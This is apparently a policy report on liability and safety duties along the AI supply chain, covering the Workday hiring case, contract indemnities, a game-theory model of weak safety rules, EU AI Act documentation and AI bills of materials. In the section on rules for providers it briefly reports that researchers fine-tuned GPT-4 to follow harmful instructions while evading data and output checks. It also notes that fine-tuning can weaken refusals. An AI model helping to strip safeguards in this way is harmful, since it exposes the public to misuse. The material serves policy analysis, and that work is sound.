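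In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California held that US discrimination laws can cover a software supplier as an employer's "agent" if the employer delegates a traditional function, such as rejecting applicants, to its software. A spreadsheet maker is not an agent when an employer uses its product to filter out older workers, because the spreadsheet takes no part in the decision. At the hearing, Lin had described a hypothetical vendor that secretly programs its tool to reject graduates of historically Black colleges. If suppliers were exempt, she reasoned, nobody would be liable for this intentional discrimination, since the employers wouldn't know about it.

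In June 2026 the judge in the Workday case allowed claims under California law as well. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that Workday's liability under that law is direct and does not depend on whether its customers broke the law. In her latest ruling, on 6 July, the judge refused to let Workday take a question about age discrimination claims straight to the appeals court, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

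None of these rulings establishes that Workday's software discriminated against anyone. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes two motions, filed on 10 November, in which Workday asked the judge to stop applicants, including more than 15,000 who had joined the age claim, from suing as a group. Workday says there is no evidence its AI scored most of them. It also says that two companies built the three disputed features, and that each employer turns them on and configures them. The judge will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

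If such a tool used another company's general model to do the scoring, the model provider's liability would be uncertain. The judge's test depends on the function an employer has delegated, and employers delegate hiring to Workday, not to a model provider they may never have heard of. In that respect, a provider that sells a model for any purpose looks more like the spreadsheet company. But unlike a spreadsheet, its model would take part in the decision.

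Evidence is also harder to get. In May 2026 another judge in the case refused to make Workday hand over its bias-testing data. Attorney-client privilege protected the data because Workday's lawyers had curated it (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*). The EU directive protects legal privilege too, so a company there might also shield its most embarrassing test results by running the tests through its lawyers.

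### How contracts shift the cost

Liability law determines whom the injured person can sue, but the contracts between the companies largely determine who ends up paying. An indemnity is a promise to cover another company's losses from a claim, and a liability cap limits how much one company can recover from another.

Under OpenAI's business terms of November 2023, the customer had to indemnify OpenAI against claims about any application the customer built. OpenAI indemnified the customer against claims that the service infringed someone's intellectual property, but not against claims that an answer had hurt somebody. The terms capped most liability at what the customer had paid in the previous twelve months, but the cap did not apply to indemnities.

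Suppose a toymaker on such terms pays $30,000 a year for its model, the model is defective, and a court awards the burned child's family $2 million. If the toymaker pays the family, it can recover at most $30,000 from the provider. If the family sues the provider instead, the provider can demand the whole $2 million back from the toymaker. Either way, the toymaker bears nearly all the cost. National law may strike out some of these terms. German courts, for example, review standard terms between businesses for fairness. A large software company can also negotiate better terms, which a small toymaker usually can't.

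The EU directive forbids any contract term or national cap that limits what the injured person can claim. It does let a manufacturer agree to waive its right to recover the compensation it has paid from a small company that supplied software for the product. Large model providers don't qualify for this waiver, and the rule doesn't protect a small integrator that buys from one.

An indemnity protects the provider only if the company that gave it can pay. If the toymaker goes bankrupt and the family can show that the model was defective, the provider has to bear the cost itself. If the family can't show this, it may get nothing, although member states may set up compensation funds for such cases.

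If the toymaker is outside the EU, the directive lets the family sue other companies too. The importer and the toymaker's authorised representative in the EU are both liable. If there is neither, the company that stores and ships the toys is liable. A shop becomes liable if it can't name a responsible EU company or its own supplier within a month of being asked. The same rule applies to online marketplaces in some circumstances. American law varies by state, but many states that normally protect shops from these lawsuits let customers sue a shop when the manufacturer is bankrupt or outside the courts' reach.

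Customers are less protected when an embedded model loses them money than when it harms their health. JPMorgan makes customers bear the losses its AI agent causes, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), and the directive does not change that.

### Should liability be the main tool?

An advantage of liability is that regulators don't need to predict every product. A toymaker that expects to pay for burns has a reason to test a toy bear before selling it, and it knows more about the bear than any authority does. Lawsuits can also reveal evidence that companies would not publish. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that several US senators of both parties want civil and criminal liability for makers and users of advanced models, arguing that it would give them more incentive to prevent harms such as attacks by rogue AI agents.

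The European Parliament had a similar argument in October 2026. In 2022 the Commission had proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make it easier to sue over careless use of AI, including for harms that product liability leaves out, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members want new legislation. The Dutch Green Kim van Sparrentak compared AI to a phone charger, saying everyone expects the manufacturer to pay if it explodes. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the AI Act is already a full rulebook and that parts of it are not yet in force. Her point about overlapping rules is fair, but the AI Act fines companies and does not compensate the people they hurt.

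A stronger objection is that a company can't lose more than it has. An integrator with $2 million in assets might sell a product that has a one in a thousand chance each year of causing $1 billion of damage. The expected damage is $1 million a year, but the integrator's own expected loss is only $2,000 a year, so it has no financial reason to spend more than that on removing the danger. Compulsory insurance could narrow the gap if insurers were willing to sell it, but some may not be. Since January 2026, US insurers have been able to use standard clauses that exclude generative AI from ordinary business liability policies.

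Liability can address much of the problem when a toy burns a child, because an insured company can pay the damages and the family knows which product to blame. If someone uses an embedded coding assistant to attack a bank, the bank may never learn which model the attacker used. Making the model provider liable would hold a company with far more money responsible, though it could still pay only after the attack. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

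## What happens when rules fall on the model maker, the integrator or both

Compensation comes only after someone is harmed, so lawmakers who want to prevent harm have to decide which company should take precautions. They can regulate integrators, make model providers responsible for what integrators do to their models, or rely on guidance and existing liability law.

### Three options

Williams and colleagues compare these options for integrators that modify a model by fine-tuning it, giving it tools or building software around it. They assume that governments will regulate the providers of powerful models anyway.

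A regulator with direct powers over integrators could step in when one of them made a model dangerous, without waiting for the provider to notice. The duties could range from registration, which would at least show the regulator who is modifying what, to a safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for its setting). The main difficulty is the number of companies. Microsoft's service for building on OpenAI's models grew from about 1,000 customer organisations in early 2023 to 18,000 by the end of that year. Compliance would burden small companies the most, and some would ignore the rules, expecting nobody to check. There may also be too few experts to write and review that many safety cases. An integrator that reaches a model only through an API may be unable to find or repair a fault inside it.

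Rules on providers would cover far fewer companies than rules on integrators, and several of those companies already do part of what the rules would require. A provider might have to test how dangerous its model becomes after likely modifications, vet customers before letting them fine-tune it, and check training data for material about chemical or biological weapons. Most of these measures are impractical once the weights are public, and they can also fail when customers fine-tune through an API. Williams and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4 to follow harmful instructions and evaded the checks on both the training data and the answers. A provider held responsible for its customers' changes may forbid useful ones, or store conversations for longer than a customer such as a hospital would like. The regulator would still have no power over the integrator,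 and a provider might set up a subsidiary to do the fine-tuning that the rules forbid.

Guidance is quicker to issue and easier to correct than a law, and courts might use it to judge whether a company took reasonable care. But neither guidance nor liability lets a regulator stop a dangerous product before it hurts someone.

Williams and colleagues recommend issuing guidance now and making any rules on providers cover the risks of modification. They would regulate integrators only if modified models continued to cause harm despite these measures. Even then, an integrator would have duties only if the original model was regulated and the integrator either knowingly made a significant change to the model's safeguards or had another reason to think its change created an unacceptable risk. Such a reason could be a warning from the provider or a large gain in the model's ability at dangerous tasks.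 The integrator would have to register and show either that its change had not raised the risk too far or that it had dealt with the risk.

This rule would sensibly leave most small companies alone, but it would also reward integrators for not testing their products. Harmless fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals without the integrator knowing, and an integrator that never tests has little reason to believe anything is wrong. Requiring a short test of refusals before and after fine-tuning would fix much of this problem. Waiting for evidence of harm has a similar weakness. Williams and colleagues found surprisingly few verified cases of harm from modified models, and suggest this may be because it is hard to prove that a modification caused the harm.

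### Who is best placed to act

Teichmann's four criteria are one way to divide duties between companies. Under control, a company answers for the parts of the product it designs or runs. Under foreseeability, the duty falls on the company that can reasonably see the harm coming. The benefit criterion resembles the polluter-pays principle, so a bank that saves money with automated credit scoring should spend some of the savings on checking it. Capability covers skill, money and technical access.

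The table applies the criteria to two harms: a summary that omits a patient's allergy, and a break-in that a criminal carries out with an embedded coding assistant.

| | Omitted allergy | Break-in |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Integrator, through instructions and checks; hospital, through review by doctors | Provider, through training; integrator, through tools and choice of customers |
| Foreseeability | Integrator and hospital | Provider, and an integrator that sells security tools |
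| Benefit | All three | Provider and integrator |
| Capability | Integrator and hospital | Mostly the provider |

Applying the criteria leads to fairly consistent answers in the allergy case, but a less clear answer in the break-in case. An integrator that has downloaded the weights has nearly all the control, but may have none of the skill needed to test for dangerous abilities. Teichmann suggests asking who has both control over the part in question and the ability to fix it, which doesn't help when no company has both.

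BSA argues that integrators should have duties in proportion to the changes they make. It wants them to take on a model provider's duties only when their changes pass a high threshold, and it wants regulators to judge the nature of a change instead of the computing power or money spent on it. Below the threshold, integrators would have to tell the next company in the chain about their changes, handle data responsibly and keep their systems secure. The objection to measuring computing power is a good one, because a little fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals. But BSA also says that a company that builds a modified model straight into its own software should never count as the model's provider. That would exempt the maker of a coding assistant from a provider's duties even if it had removed the model's refusals and made the product dangerous.

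The four criteria and BSA's proposal are both meant to identify the company best placed to do each job. They focus less on how the other companies will respond once the law assigns that job.

### How a weak rule can make a product less safe

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) studied that response in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* using a game, a mathematical model in which each company chooses what pays it best. In *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* (Fast Company Middle East), Laufer compares the problem to food safety. If the law requires restaurants to inspect every ingredient but requires nothing of large suppliers, the suppliers may relax their own checks.

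In the simplest version, one provider brings a model to a safety level b₀, and one integrator then raises it to b₁, the safety of the finished product. Customers pay more for safer products, so revenue is r × b₁. The provider receives a share d of the revenue and the integrator receives the rest. Each company's cost rises with the square of the safety it adds, so each further improvement costs more than the last. Their payoffs, meaning revenue minus cost, are:

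Provider: d·r·b₁ − c₀·b₀²

Integrator: (1 − d)·r·b₁ − c₁·(b₁ − b₀)²

Either company can also refuse to take part, in which case both get nothing. Suppose r = 4, the companies split revenue equally (d = 0.5), and both cost factors, c₀ and c₁, are 1. The provider's payoff is then 2b₁ − b₀², and the integrator's is 2b₁ − (b₁ − b₀)².

The provider moves first, so it must anticipate the integrator's choice. For the integrator, one more unit of safety brings in 2 and costs 2(b₁ − b₀). It raises safety until these are equal, at b₁ = b₀ + 1. The provider's payoff is therefore 2(b₀ + 1) − b₀², which is highest at b₀ = 1. Without rules, the finished product reaches a safety level of 2, and each company's payoff is 4 − 1 = 3.

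Now a regulator requires the integrator to reach at least 1.6 and asks nothing of the provider. This looks harmless because the product is already safer than that. But the provider now has a new option:

- If it still invests 1, the integrator goes to 2 as before, and the provider gets 3.
- If it invests nothing, the integrator would choose to stop at 1 but has to reach 1.6. The provider gets 2 × 1.6 = 3.2 and spends nothing.

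No investment between 0 and 1 is better for the provider. If it invested up to 0.6, the integrator would still stop at a safety level of 1.6, so the provider would spend more without earning more. Above 0.6, the rule no longer affects the integrator, and the provider's best choice is 1 again. The provider therefore invests nothing. The integrator's payoff falls from 3 to 3.2 − 2.56 = 0.64, which is still better than dropping out. The integrator does 1.6 units of safety work instead of 1, but the finished product is less safe than before.

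The same steps show which floors backfire. With a floor F on the integrator, a provider that invests nothing gets 2F, which is more than 3 when F is above 1.5. The integrator's payoff is then 2F − F², so it stays in business as long as F is no higher than 2. The product's safety is then F. Every floor above 1.5 and below 2 therefore makes the product less safe than no rule at all, while lower floors change nothing. The worst floors, just above 1.5, remove almost a quarter of the product's safety.

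For any value of r, if the companies have equal costs and split revenue equally, the harmful floors lie between 75% and 100% of the unregulated safety level. Laufer and colleagues prove that, with costs of this form, some floor on the integrator backfires whenever both companies get a share of the revenue. The range of harmful floors is wider when the provider's share is larger.

### Floors for both companies

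Suppose the regulator instead requires the provider to reach 1.2 and the integrator 2.4. The provider stops at 1.2, because the integrator has to reach 2.4 anyway and any further investment by the provider would only reduce the amount the integrator has to add. The integrator adds the other 1.2. Each company gets 4.8 − 1.44 = 3.36. The product is safer and both companies are better off than without rules.

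The provider and the integrator could not have reached this result just by promising each other to do more, because only the two floors make the promise binding. Once the provider had invested 1.2, the integrator would do slightly better by stopping at 2.2, for a payoff of 3.4. That would leave the provider with 2.96, less than it gets without any deal, so a provider that expects this goes back to investing 1. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why some companies call for regulation, though a large company may also want rules that its smaller rivals can't afford.

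| Floor on provider | Floor on integrator | Provider's investment | Final safety | Provider's payoff | Integrator's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 1.6 | 0 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 0.64 |
| None | 2.4 | 0.21 | 2.4 | 4.76 | 0 |
| 1.2 | None | 1.2 | 2.2 | 2.96 | 3.4 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 3.35 | 1.91 |
| 1.2 | 2.4 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 3.36 | 3.36 |

A strict rule on the integrator alone also raises safety to 2.4. The provider invests just enough to keep the integrator from quitting and takes all the profit, so any unexpected cost would drive the integrator out. A rule on the provider alone never backfires in this game, but it achieves less. Regulating both companies can make the product less safe than before, as happens with floors of 0.5 and 1.8, when the provider halves its investment. The EU has rules for both providers and makers of high-risk systems. In this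 game, such a pair of rules could backfire only if, without rules, products would be safer than the integrator's floor requires and the provider would invest more than its own floor requires.

### How well the game fits real companies

*The backfiring effect of weak AI safety regulation*, the version published in 2026, describes its numerical examples as illustrations, "not calibrated measurements of contemporary regulation". Several of the game's assumptions fit the AI industry only loosely.

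In the example the revenue share stays at one half, but the companies could renegotiate it after hearing about the rule. With a floor of 1.6, a provider whose share is slightly below 0.4 does better by continuing to invest, because at that share it spends less on safety and would save less by stopping. Safety then returns to 2. The companies have a strong reason to make this deal, because their combined payoff rises from 3.84 to about 5.92. The integrator would have to compensate the provider, whose payoff drops from 3.2 to about 2.56.

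Bargaining does not remove the problem completely. In a June 2025 revision, Laufer and colleagues tried 98 ways of dividing revenue under many pairs of floors, and some pairs backfired under each of three standard theories of how companies bargain. But bargaining can make the damage much smaller. In the example here, if the companies choose the share that gives them the highest combined payoff, only floors between about 1.76 and 2 backfire, and the product loses at most an eighth of its safety. Real providers tend to charge by the amount of text processed rather than take a share of revenue, but the two methods are similar if a safer product attracts more use. If the integrator pays a flat fee, the provider gains nothing directly from a safer product, so it has little reason to invest in safety with or without the rule.

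Laufer and colleagues leave competition to later work. Under the 1.6 floor, an integrator gets 0.64 with a provider that invests nothing and 3 with one that still invests 1, so it would switch if a rival offered the safer model on the same terms. This could prevent backfiring altogether, but only if integrators can tell which model is safer and have enough suppliers to choose from. The hospital summariser's maker could easily compare how two models handle allergies, but not how well they resist an attacker. Competition between integrators might make matters worse by lowering prices until none of them can afford to exceed the legal minimum.

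A provider usually sells one model to thousands of integrators, and a rule may cover only some of them. Suppose the integrators in the example are identical and the provider's costs would still lead it to invest 1 without rules. A floor of 1.6 then backfires only if it applies to more than 80% of the integrators, because otherwise cutting safety would lose the provider too much revenue from the rest. A floor of 1.9 needs to apply to only a little more than 20%. If it applies to a quarter of them, the provider's investment falls to 0.75, and safety falls from 2 to 1.9 in the regulated products and to 1.75 in the others. A mild rule for hospital software could therefore make a shop's chatbot less safe. The provider could avoid this by selling different versions to different customers, as some already do for security work.

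The assumption that customers pay for safety is more doubtful. *Catalytic Regulation* (Arbel, 2026) recounts how Ford promoted safety in 1956, offering seat belts for an extra $9, and gained no competitive edge. A parent in a toy shop can't see how a talking bear will behave after half an hour, and when someone uses a coding assistant to attack a bank, the bank is not the assistant's customer. If safety brings in no revenue and companies have no other reason to provide it, they invest nothing in it without a rule, so a weak minimum standard can't reduce safety. Weak rules are therefore more likely to backfire where buyers already check quality, as hospitals may do. For misuse of frontier capabilities, the more likely problem is that companies invest too little from the start.

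In the game, safety is also a single quantity that each company adds to. In practice, an integrator can't always replace what the provider leaves out. It can add a check for missing medicines, but it can't do much about dangerous abilities inside a model it reaches through an API. If the law required integrators to control those abilities, none could comply when the provider neglected them, so the provider would have to keep investing or lose its customers. A rule that measures only what integrators can easily fix is more worrying, because a product could pass every test while the provider did less about everything else. Laufer and colleagues add performance as a second quantity, and backfiring persists unless safety and performance conflict so strongly that companies invest in only one. But they assume that an integrator never reduces safety, although they acknowledge in a footnote that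 fine-tuning can do so.

### What evidence would settle the question

If a rule for integrators backfired, the provider's model on its own would be less safe after the rule took effect, integrators would do more work, and finished products would be less safe than before, with many only just meeting the legal minimum. Researchers could look for this pattern by running the same tests on the bare model and on finished products, before and after the rule. If the bare model stayed as safe as before, or if most products remained well above the minimum, the rule would not have backfired.

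Models change for many reasons, so researchers would need a comparison. California's law on companion chatbots, which took effect in January 2026 and requires a protocol for suicidal users, allows one. Researchers could test bare models from before and after that date, comparing their answers about suicide with their answers about a danger the law doesn't cover, such as gambling. If answers about gambling improved while those about suicide stayed the same or got worse, the theory would gain some support. This would not be proof, because providers run their own chatbots and have faced lawsuits over suicides, which gives them separate reasons to improve those answers. Colorado's rules for hiring tools, which begin in January 2027, will allow a similar test with bias in the ranking of job applicants.

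Anthropic planned election safeguards for its own chatbot before its API, but no rule on integrators prompted this. The delay for the API therefore shows only that a provider may leave safety work to its customers, not that regulation makes it do so.

An experiment could test this reasoning by having pairs of people play provider and integrator for real money, with and without a weak floor. If the first player rarely cut back when the floor was present, the theory would look doubtful even in the simple setting that suits it best. If most first players did cut back, large companies might still behave differently, and the best evidence on that is in their internal budgets and test results. The EU's AI Office could ask model providers for records of safety testing from before and after December 2027, when the duties for makers of high-risk systems begin.

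## Passing safety information along the supply chain

In the game between provider and integrator, the integrator knows how safe the provider's model is before deciding how much work to add. Real integrators often have to guess how safe the model is, and a hospital that buys an integrator's product usually knows even less.

Integrators mainly need a model's tested limits, its known failures and notice of changes. The maker of the hospital summariser would want to know, for example, that the model becomes unreliable on notes longer than 20 pages, that it sometimes confuses micrograms with milligrams, and that a new version will replace it in June. The maker could then split long notes, add a check on units and repeat its tests in May. Without this information, it would have to discover the problems through its own testing, or after a patient receives the wrong dose.

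The hospital needs to know what the integrator changed. It also needs to know which model is inside the summariser, so that it can act on warnings about that model. A doctor needs much less, and a reminder to check every dose will probably help them more than the model's name. A parent choosing a talking toy, however, might reasonably want the name.

Chemicals law uses one standard document, the safety data sheet, to pass safety information to buyers. AI has several partial substitutes, most of which reach the integrator but go no further.

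### What the EU AI Act gives integrators

Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document each model, keep the documentation up to date and give part of it to integrators. The European Commission's *Recital 101* explains that integrators need to understand a model both to build with it and to meet their own legal duties. The provider must give this information to any company that intends to integrate the model, so the summariser's maker can ask for it even if the maker buys access from a cloud host and is unknown to the provider.

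The minimum contents for integrators are in the European Commission's *Annex XII*. Annex XI lists what the provider must have ready for the authorities.

| | Integrators receive | Only authorities can ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Intended tasks, suitable kinds of product, usage policy, licence, release date | – |
| Design | Architecture, number of parameters, formats and maximum size of inputs and outputs, tools needed for integration | Main design choices and the reasons for them |
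| Training data | Type, origin and how the provider prepared it | Amount, how the provider selected it, checks for bias |
| Training | – | Computing power, time and energy |
| Testing | No item on the list | Evaluation results; for models with systemic risk, also the results of deliberate attacks on the model |

The gap in the testing row matters most for safety. The minimum list for the documentation doesn't mention test results, known failures or notice of a new version, so a provider could complete every item without telling the summariser's maker about the confusion over micrograms. A provider that hid a serious known failure would probably still break the law, because Article 53 says the documentation must give integrators a good understanding of the model's "capabilities and limitations".

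Providers can also withhold trade secrets and confidential business information from integrators. For example, a provider might describe its training data as "public web pages and licensed text" without naming the publishers. Secrecy is easy to justify for training methods, which competitors would like to copy, but much harder to justify for failures. Learning that a model confuses units is very useful to a hospital and of little use to a competitor. The Act does not specify how to separate information that providers may withhold from information they must share.

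In July 2025 the European Commission (2025) published a voluntary code of practice that makes the duty more concrete. Its documentation form marks each item as meant for integrators, the AI Office or national authorities. Providers that sign the code agree to publish a contact address for requests and to give integrators any further information they need to understand the model, normally within 14 days. This should help integrators that know what to ask, but it does less for those that have never thought about units.

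An integrator that downloads a model may get none of this documentation, because the Act usually exempts free models from providing it. The public gets only a summary of each model's training content, in the format set by the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content*. Free models must have this summary too, but it is more useful to a publisher looking for its own articles than to a hospital.

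From December 2027, companies that sell high-risk systems will also have to give deployers instructions that state how accurate the system is and when it may create risks. The Act does not require those instructions to name the model the system uses.

### From software lists to AI bills of materials

SecurityWeek's *G7 Countries Release AI SBOM Guidance* describes a software bill of materials as "a detailed, machine-readable manifest" of a product's components. Most software contains components that other people wrote, and buyers often don't know this. In December 2021, researchers disclosed a serious flaw in Log4j, a free component that records what a program does. Many organisations spent weeks working out which of their products contained it. With a bill of materials for each product, they could have searched for Log4j by computer in minutes. The US government had published a set of minimum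 fields for these lists in July 2021, including each component's supplier, name and version.

An ordinary software list can miss an AI model. If the summariser calls a model through an API, the product contains no model file, so a program that scans for components finds only the code that makes the call. A downloaded model does appear as a file, but its name doesn't show what data the model was trained on or whether it was later fine-tuned. An AI bill of materials adds these details, along with licences and known limitations.

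The two formats in common use were originally made for ordinary software. CycloneDX, from the security foundation OWASP, added models and datasets in 2023, and SPDX, from the Linux Foundation, added them in 2024. In either format, one list can refer to another, so the summariser's maker could list its own instructions, search software and fine-tuning data, then point to the provider's list for the model if the provider has published one.

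On 12 May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published its first guidance on the minimum elements these lists should contain for AI, in addition to the ordinary software elements. The guidance groups the AI elements into seven clusters, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Cyber Agencies Issue New SBOMs for AI Guidance*. It is voluntary, but Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) suggests that following it could help companies meet some of their duties under the EU AI Act.

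The minimum contents of an ordinary software bill of materials (SBOM) also changed in July, when the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partners from more than a dozen countries issued *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (CISA, 2026). It replaces the 2021 US list and covers AI software and software that runs in the cloud, according to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on minimum elements for a software bill of materials*. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) adds that both kinds may need extra fields. A cloud-based summariser that uses another company's model is both kinds, so the minimum fields are likely to be too few for it.

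From December 2027, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require makers of many connected products to keep a software bill of materials listing at least the main components. They must show it to the authorities on request but don't have to publish it, so a parent who buys a talking bear may still not see it. It is also unclear whether an AI model the bear uses over the internet counts as one of its components.

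### California's hidden marks

California's AI Transparency Act, passed in 2024 as SB 942, requires providers to place a hidden mark in images, video and audio that their systems create or alter. The mark identifies the provider, the system and its version, and the time of creation. Providers must also offer a free tool that reads the mark, so someone who receives a picture from a photo app can find out which system made it. The law doesn't cover text, so it would not help a doctor reading an AI-generated summary.

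The rules for companies that license a system from a provider have already changed once. The Act was due to take effect in January 2026, but a later law moved the date to 2 August. From then, the Act required providers to include a flow-down term in their contracts, obliging each licensee to keep the system's ability to add the mark. If a provider knew that a licensee had modified the system so that it could no longer add the mark, the provider had to revoke the licence within 96 hours, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.3*. The National Law Review puts the penalty for a provider that broke the Act at $5,000 per violation, with each day counting as a separate violation.

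The revocation rule lasted less than two months. On 30 September, a new law called SB 1000 replaced it with immediate effect. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) describes the new procedure:

1. When a provider licenses its system, it must tell the licensee about the licensee's duties under the Act.
2. If the provider knows that an identifiable licensee has modified the system so that it no longer complies, it has 72 hours to end the licensee's permission to use the system or to notify the licensee.
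3. A licensee that receives a notice has 96 hours to fix the system or stop using it, and must report to the provider which it did.
4. If the licensee doesn't report, or reports that it did neither, the provider must report it to the state's Attorney General.

An app can now produce unmarked pictures for up to a week after the provider finds out (72 + 96 hours), compared with four days under the old rule. In return, an integrator that accidentally disabled the mark while fine-tuning can try to repair it and keep its product running. This seems a good trade. If revocation were still the only remedy, a provider might hesitate to admit that it knew about a problem. The Attorney General also learns about licensees that ignore the warning. Before, a revoked licensee could move to another provider without the state noticing.

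SB 1000 also removed a threshold that had limited the Act to systems with more than a million monthly users. A small company that builds a photo app on someone else's model may now count as a provider, depending on how courts read the law's phrase "creates, codes, or otherwise produces".

Both versions are weak because they depend on what the provider knows. SB 1000 states that providers do not have to monitor or investigate their licensees, so a provider that never checks on them has nothing to report. The word "identifiable" also excludes strangers who downloaded a model's weights. A dishonest app could also leave the system unchanged and remove the mark from each finished picture. Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) lists, among the laws signed that day, a ban on deleting digital watermarks, which may cover this case.

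### A specimen record

The table shows what a useful record might contain for WardNote, an imaginary summariser sold to EU hospitals. WardNote runs on Heron 2, an imaginary closed-licence model released in March 2026. The example assumes that WardNote is neither a medical device nor a high-risk system. "Required" means that the EU AI Act already requires the model provider to give the integrator the information. "Nobody" means that no one supplies it, either by law or as normal business practice.

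| Field | Entry | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Model and release date | Heron 2, March 2026 | Required |
| Intended tasks and usage policy | Writing and analysing text; no diagnosis without a doctor's review | Required |
| Maximum input | About 300 pages | Required |
| Origin of training data | Public web pages, licensed journals | Required, except for trade secrets |
| Known failures | Sometimes confuses micrograms and milligrams in long notes | Partly required, as a "limitation" |
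| Training compute | 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Authorities only |
| Exact version in use | Version of 3 March; WardNote's staff approve each change | Voluntary |
| Integrator's changes | Fine-tuned on 50,000 discharge letters; searches earlier letters | Voluntary |
| Other components | Speech recognition model, search software, filter for names | Voluntary |
| Errors in the finished product | Left out a medicine in 4 of 3,000 test notes | Voluntary |
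| Refusals before and after integration | Heron 2 alone refused 97 of 100 hacking requests; WardNote refused 71 | Nobody |
| Provider's safeguards missing from this route | Review of flagged conversations by the provider's staff | Nobody |

The integrator does not have to pass any of the required information on to the hospital, and the hospital has no right under the AI Act to know that WardNote runs on Heron 2. In China, an app open to the public would have to display the model's name.

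The two fields that nobody supplies would take fairly little work to fill in. WardNote's maker already has access to both the bare model and its own product, so it could send the same 100 requests to each in an afternoon. With a sample that small, the margin of error for the product is about nine percentage points, but a drop from 97 to 71 is far too large to be chance. The hospital would learn from the result that a stolen password is more dangerous than the provider's own tests suggest. The result would also embarrass the integrator, which is probably why such figures are so hard to find.

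Only the provider can fill in the other missing field, the list of safeguards, but it would have to write that list only once for all its customers.

### How much companies disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the third edition of an annual scorecard, provides evidence on what providers disclose. It scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Of these, 34 covered the resources that go into a model, such as data and computing power, 30 covered the model itself, and 36 covered its distribution and use. Two researchers scored each indicator separately and agreed 89.4% of the time. The companies could then dispute their scores, which gained them almost ten points on average.

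The average score was about 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. The average in 2024 was 58, but the 17-point drop is not a reliable measure of how much less open companies became. Wan and colleagues replaced more than half of the indicators and made several others stricter. Also, only seven companies wrote their own reports, half as many as the year before, and the researchers had to search for the other six companies' information. Some companies did become more secretive. AI21 Labs, for example, stopped disclosing the computing power it used for training.

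The results on particular questions are more useful to an integrator:

| Information | Companies disclosing it, out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Log of changes to the model | 13 |
| Results of capability tests | 12 |
| Rules for naming and retiring versions | 7 |
| Results of risk tests, published at release | 4 |
| Evidence of how well safeguards work | 3 |
| Detailed statistics on how much people use the model | 0 |

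An integrator can find out that a model has changed, but often not how long the old version will remain available. It can also learn much more about a model's strengths than about its weaknesses. Wan and colleagues offer the plausible explanation that good capability results attract customers, while published risks could be used in a lawsuit.

The companies scored better on distribution and use than on data and computing power, mostly because they publish usage policies and advice for developers. They disclosed only 25% of the information the index looked for on the amount and type of use, and 29% on who uses the model and in which products. Even these figures may overstate how much the companies know, because a company can also earn a point by admitting that it lacks some information and naming whoever has it. IBM and Writer, two of the best scorers, said that they lacked important information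 from deployers about how people use their models.

Companies that sell mainly to other businesses scored on average more than twice as high as those that sell to both businesses and consumers. This may be because business customers ask more questions. If so, a hospital group that refuses to buy a summariser without a completed record could get one when a single hospital couldn't. However, only four of the scored companies sell mainly to businesses, and one of them, Amazon, scored just 39.

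The index measures only public information about models on sale in May 2025, so it can't show what integrators receive privately under Article 53. Newer models may come with better documentation. Seven of the 13 companies had signed the EU code of practice in full, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek, which publish widely used model weights, had not.

Bills of materials have a similar problem with missing information. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, studied lists generated for models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. The lists contained everything the format requires but only limited information specific to AI. A program can fill in a model's name and format, but it can't describe training data or limitations that the model's author never wrote down. WardNote's maker could therefore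 hand over a list that passes an automatic check but leaves out most of what the hospital wants to know. Hugging Face includes many amateur projects, so the study may underestimate how complete the lists for commercial models are. But it measured only whether information was present, and some of that information may be wrong.

### Unread, outdated or useful to attackers

Long documents of this kind probably go unread. A hospital that uses 400 software products won't study a 40-page description of each, and a doctor won't study any. But a bill of materials can be searched. If a warning about Heron 2 arrives, the hospital's IT department can search all 400 lists for the name and find that WardNote and two other products are affected. This works only if the lists use the same name for the model and someone sends the warning. Software has a widely used public catalogue that gives each known flaw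 its own number, but no catalogue of faults in AI models is as widely used.

Lists of AI components also go out of date faster than lists of ordinary software. The French cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, expects the G7's guidance itself to change as AI develops (*Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence*, 2026). If an integrator switches between models, a printed record can be wrong within a day. The solution is to produce the record automatically. OpenAI's and Anthropic's APIs return the model's name with every answer, so WardNote could store that name beside each summary. If a fault were discovered in June, the hospital could then find every summary that the faulty version wrote in May. The record still wouldn't show changes that happen under the same version name, such as the server faults that affected Claude in 2025, so it can't replace repeated testing.

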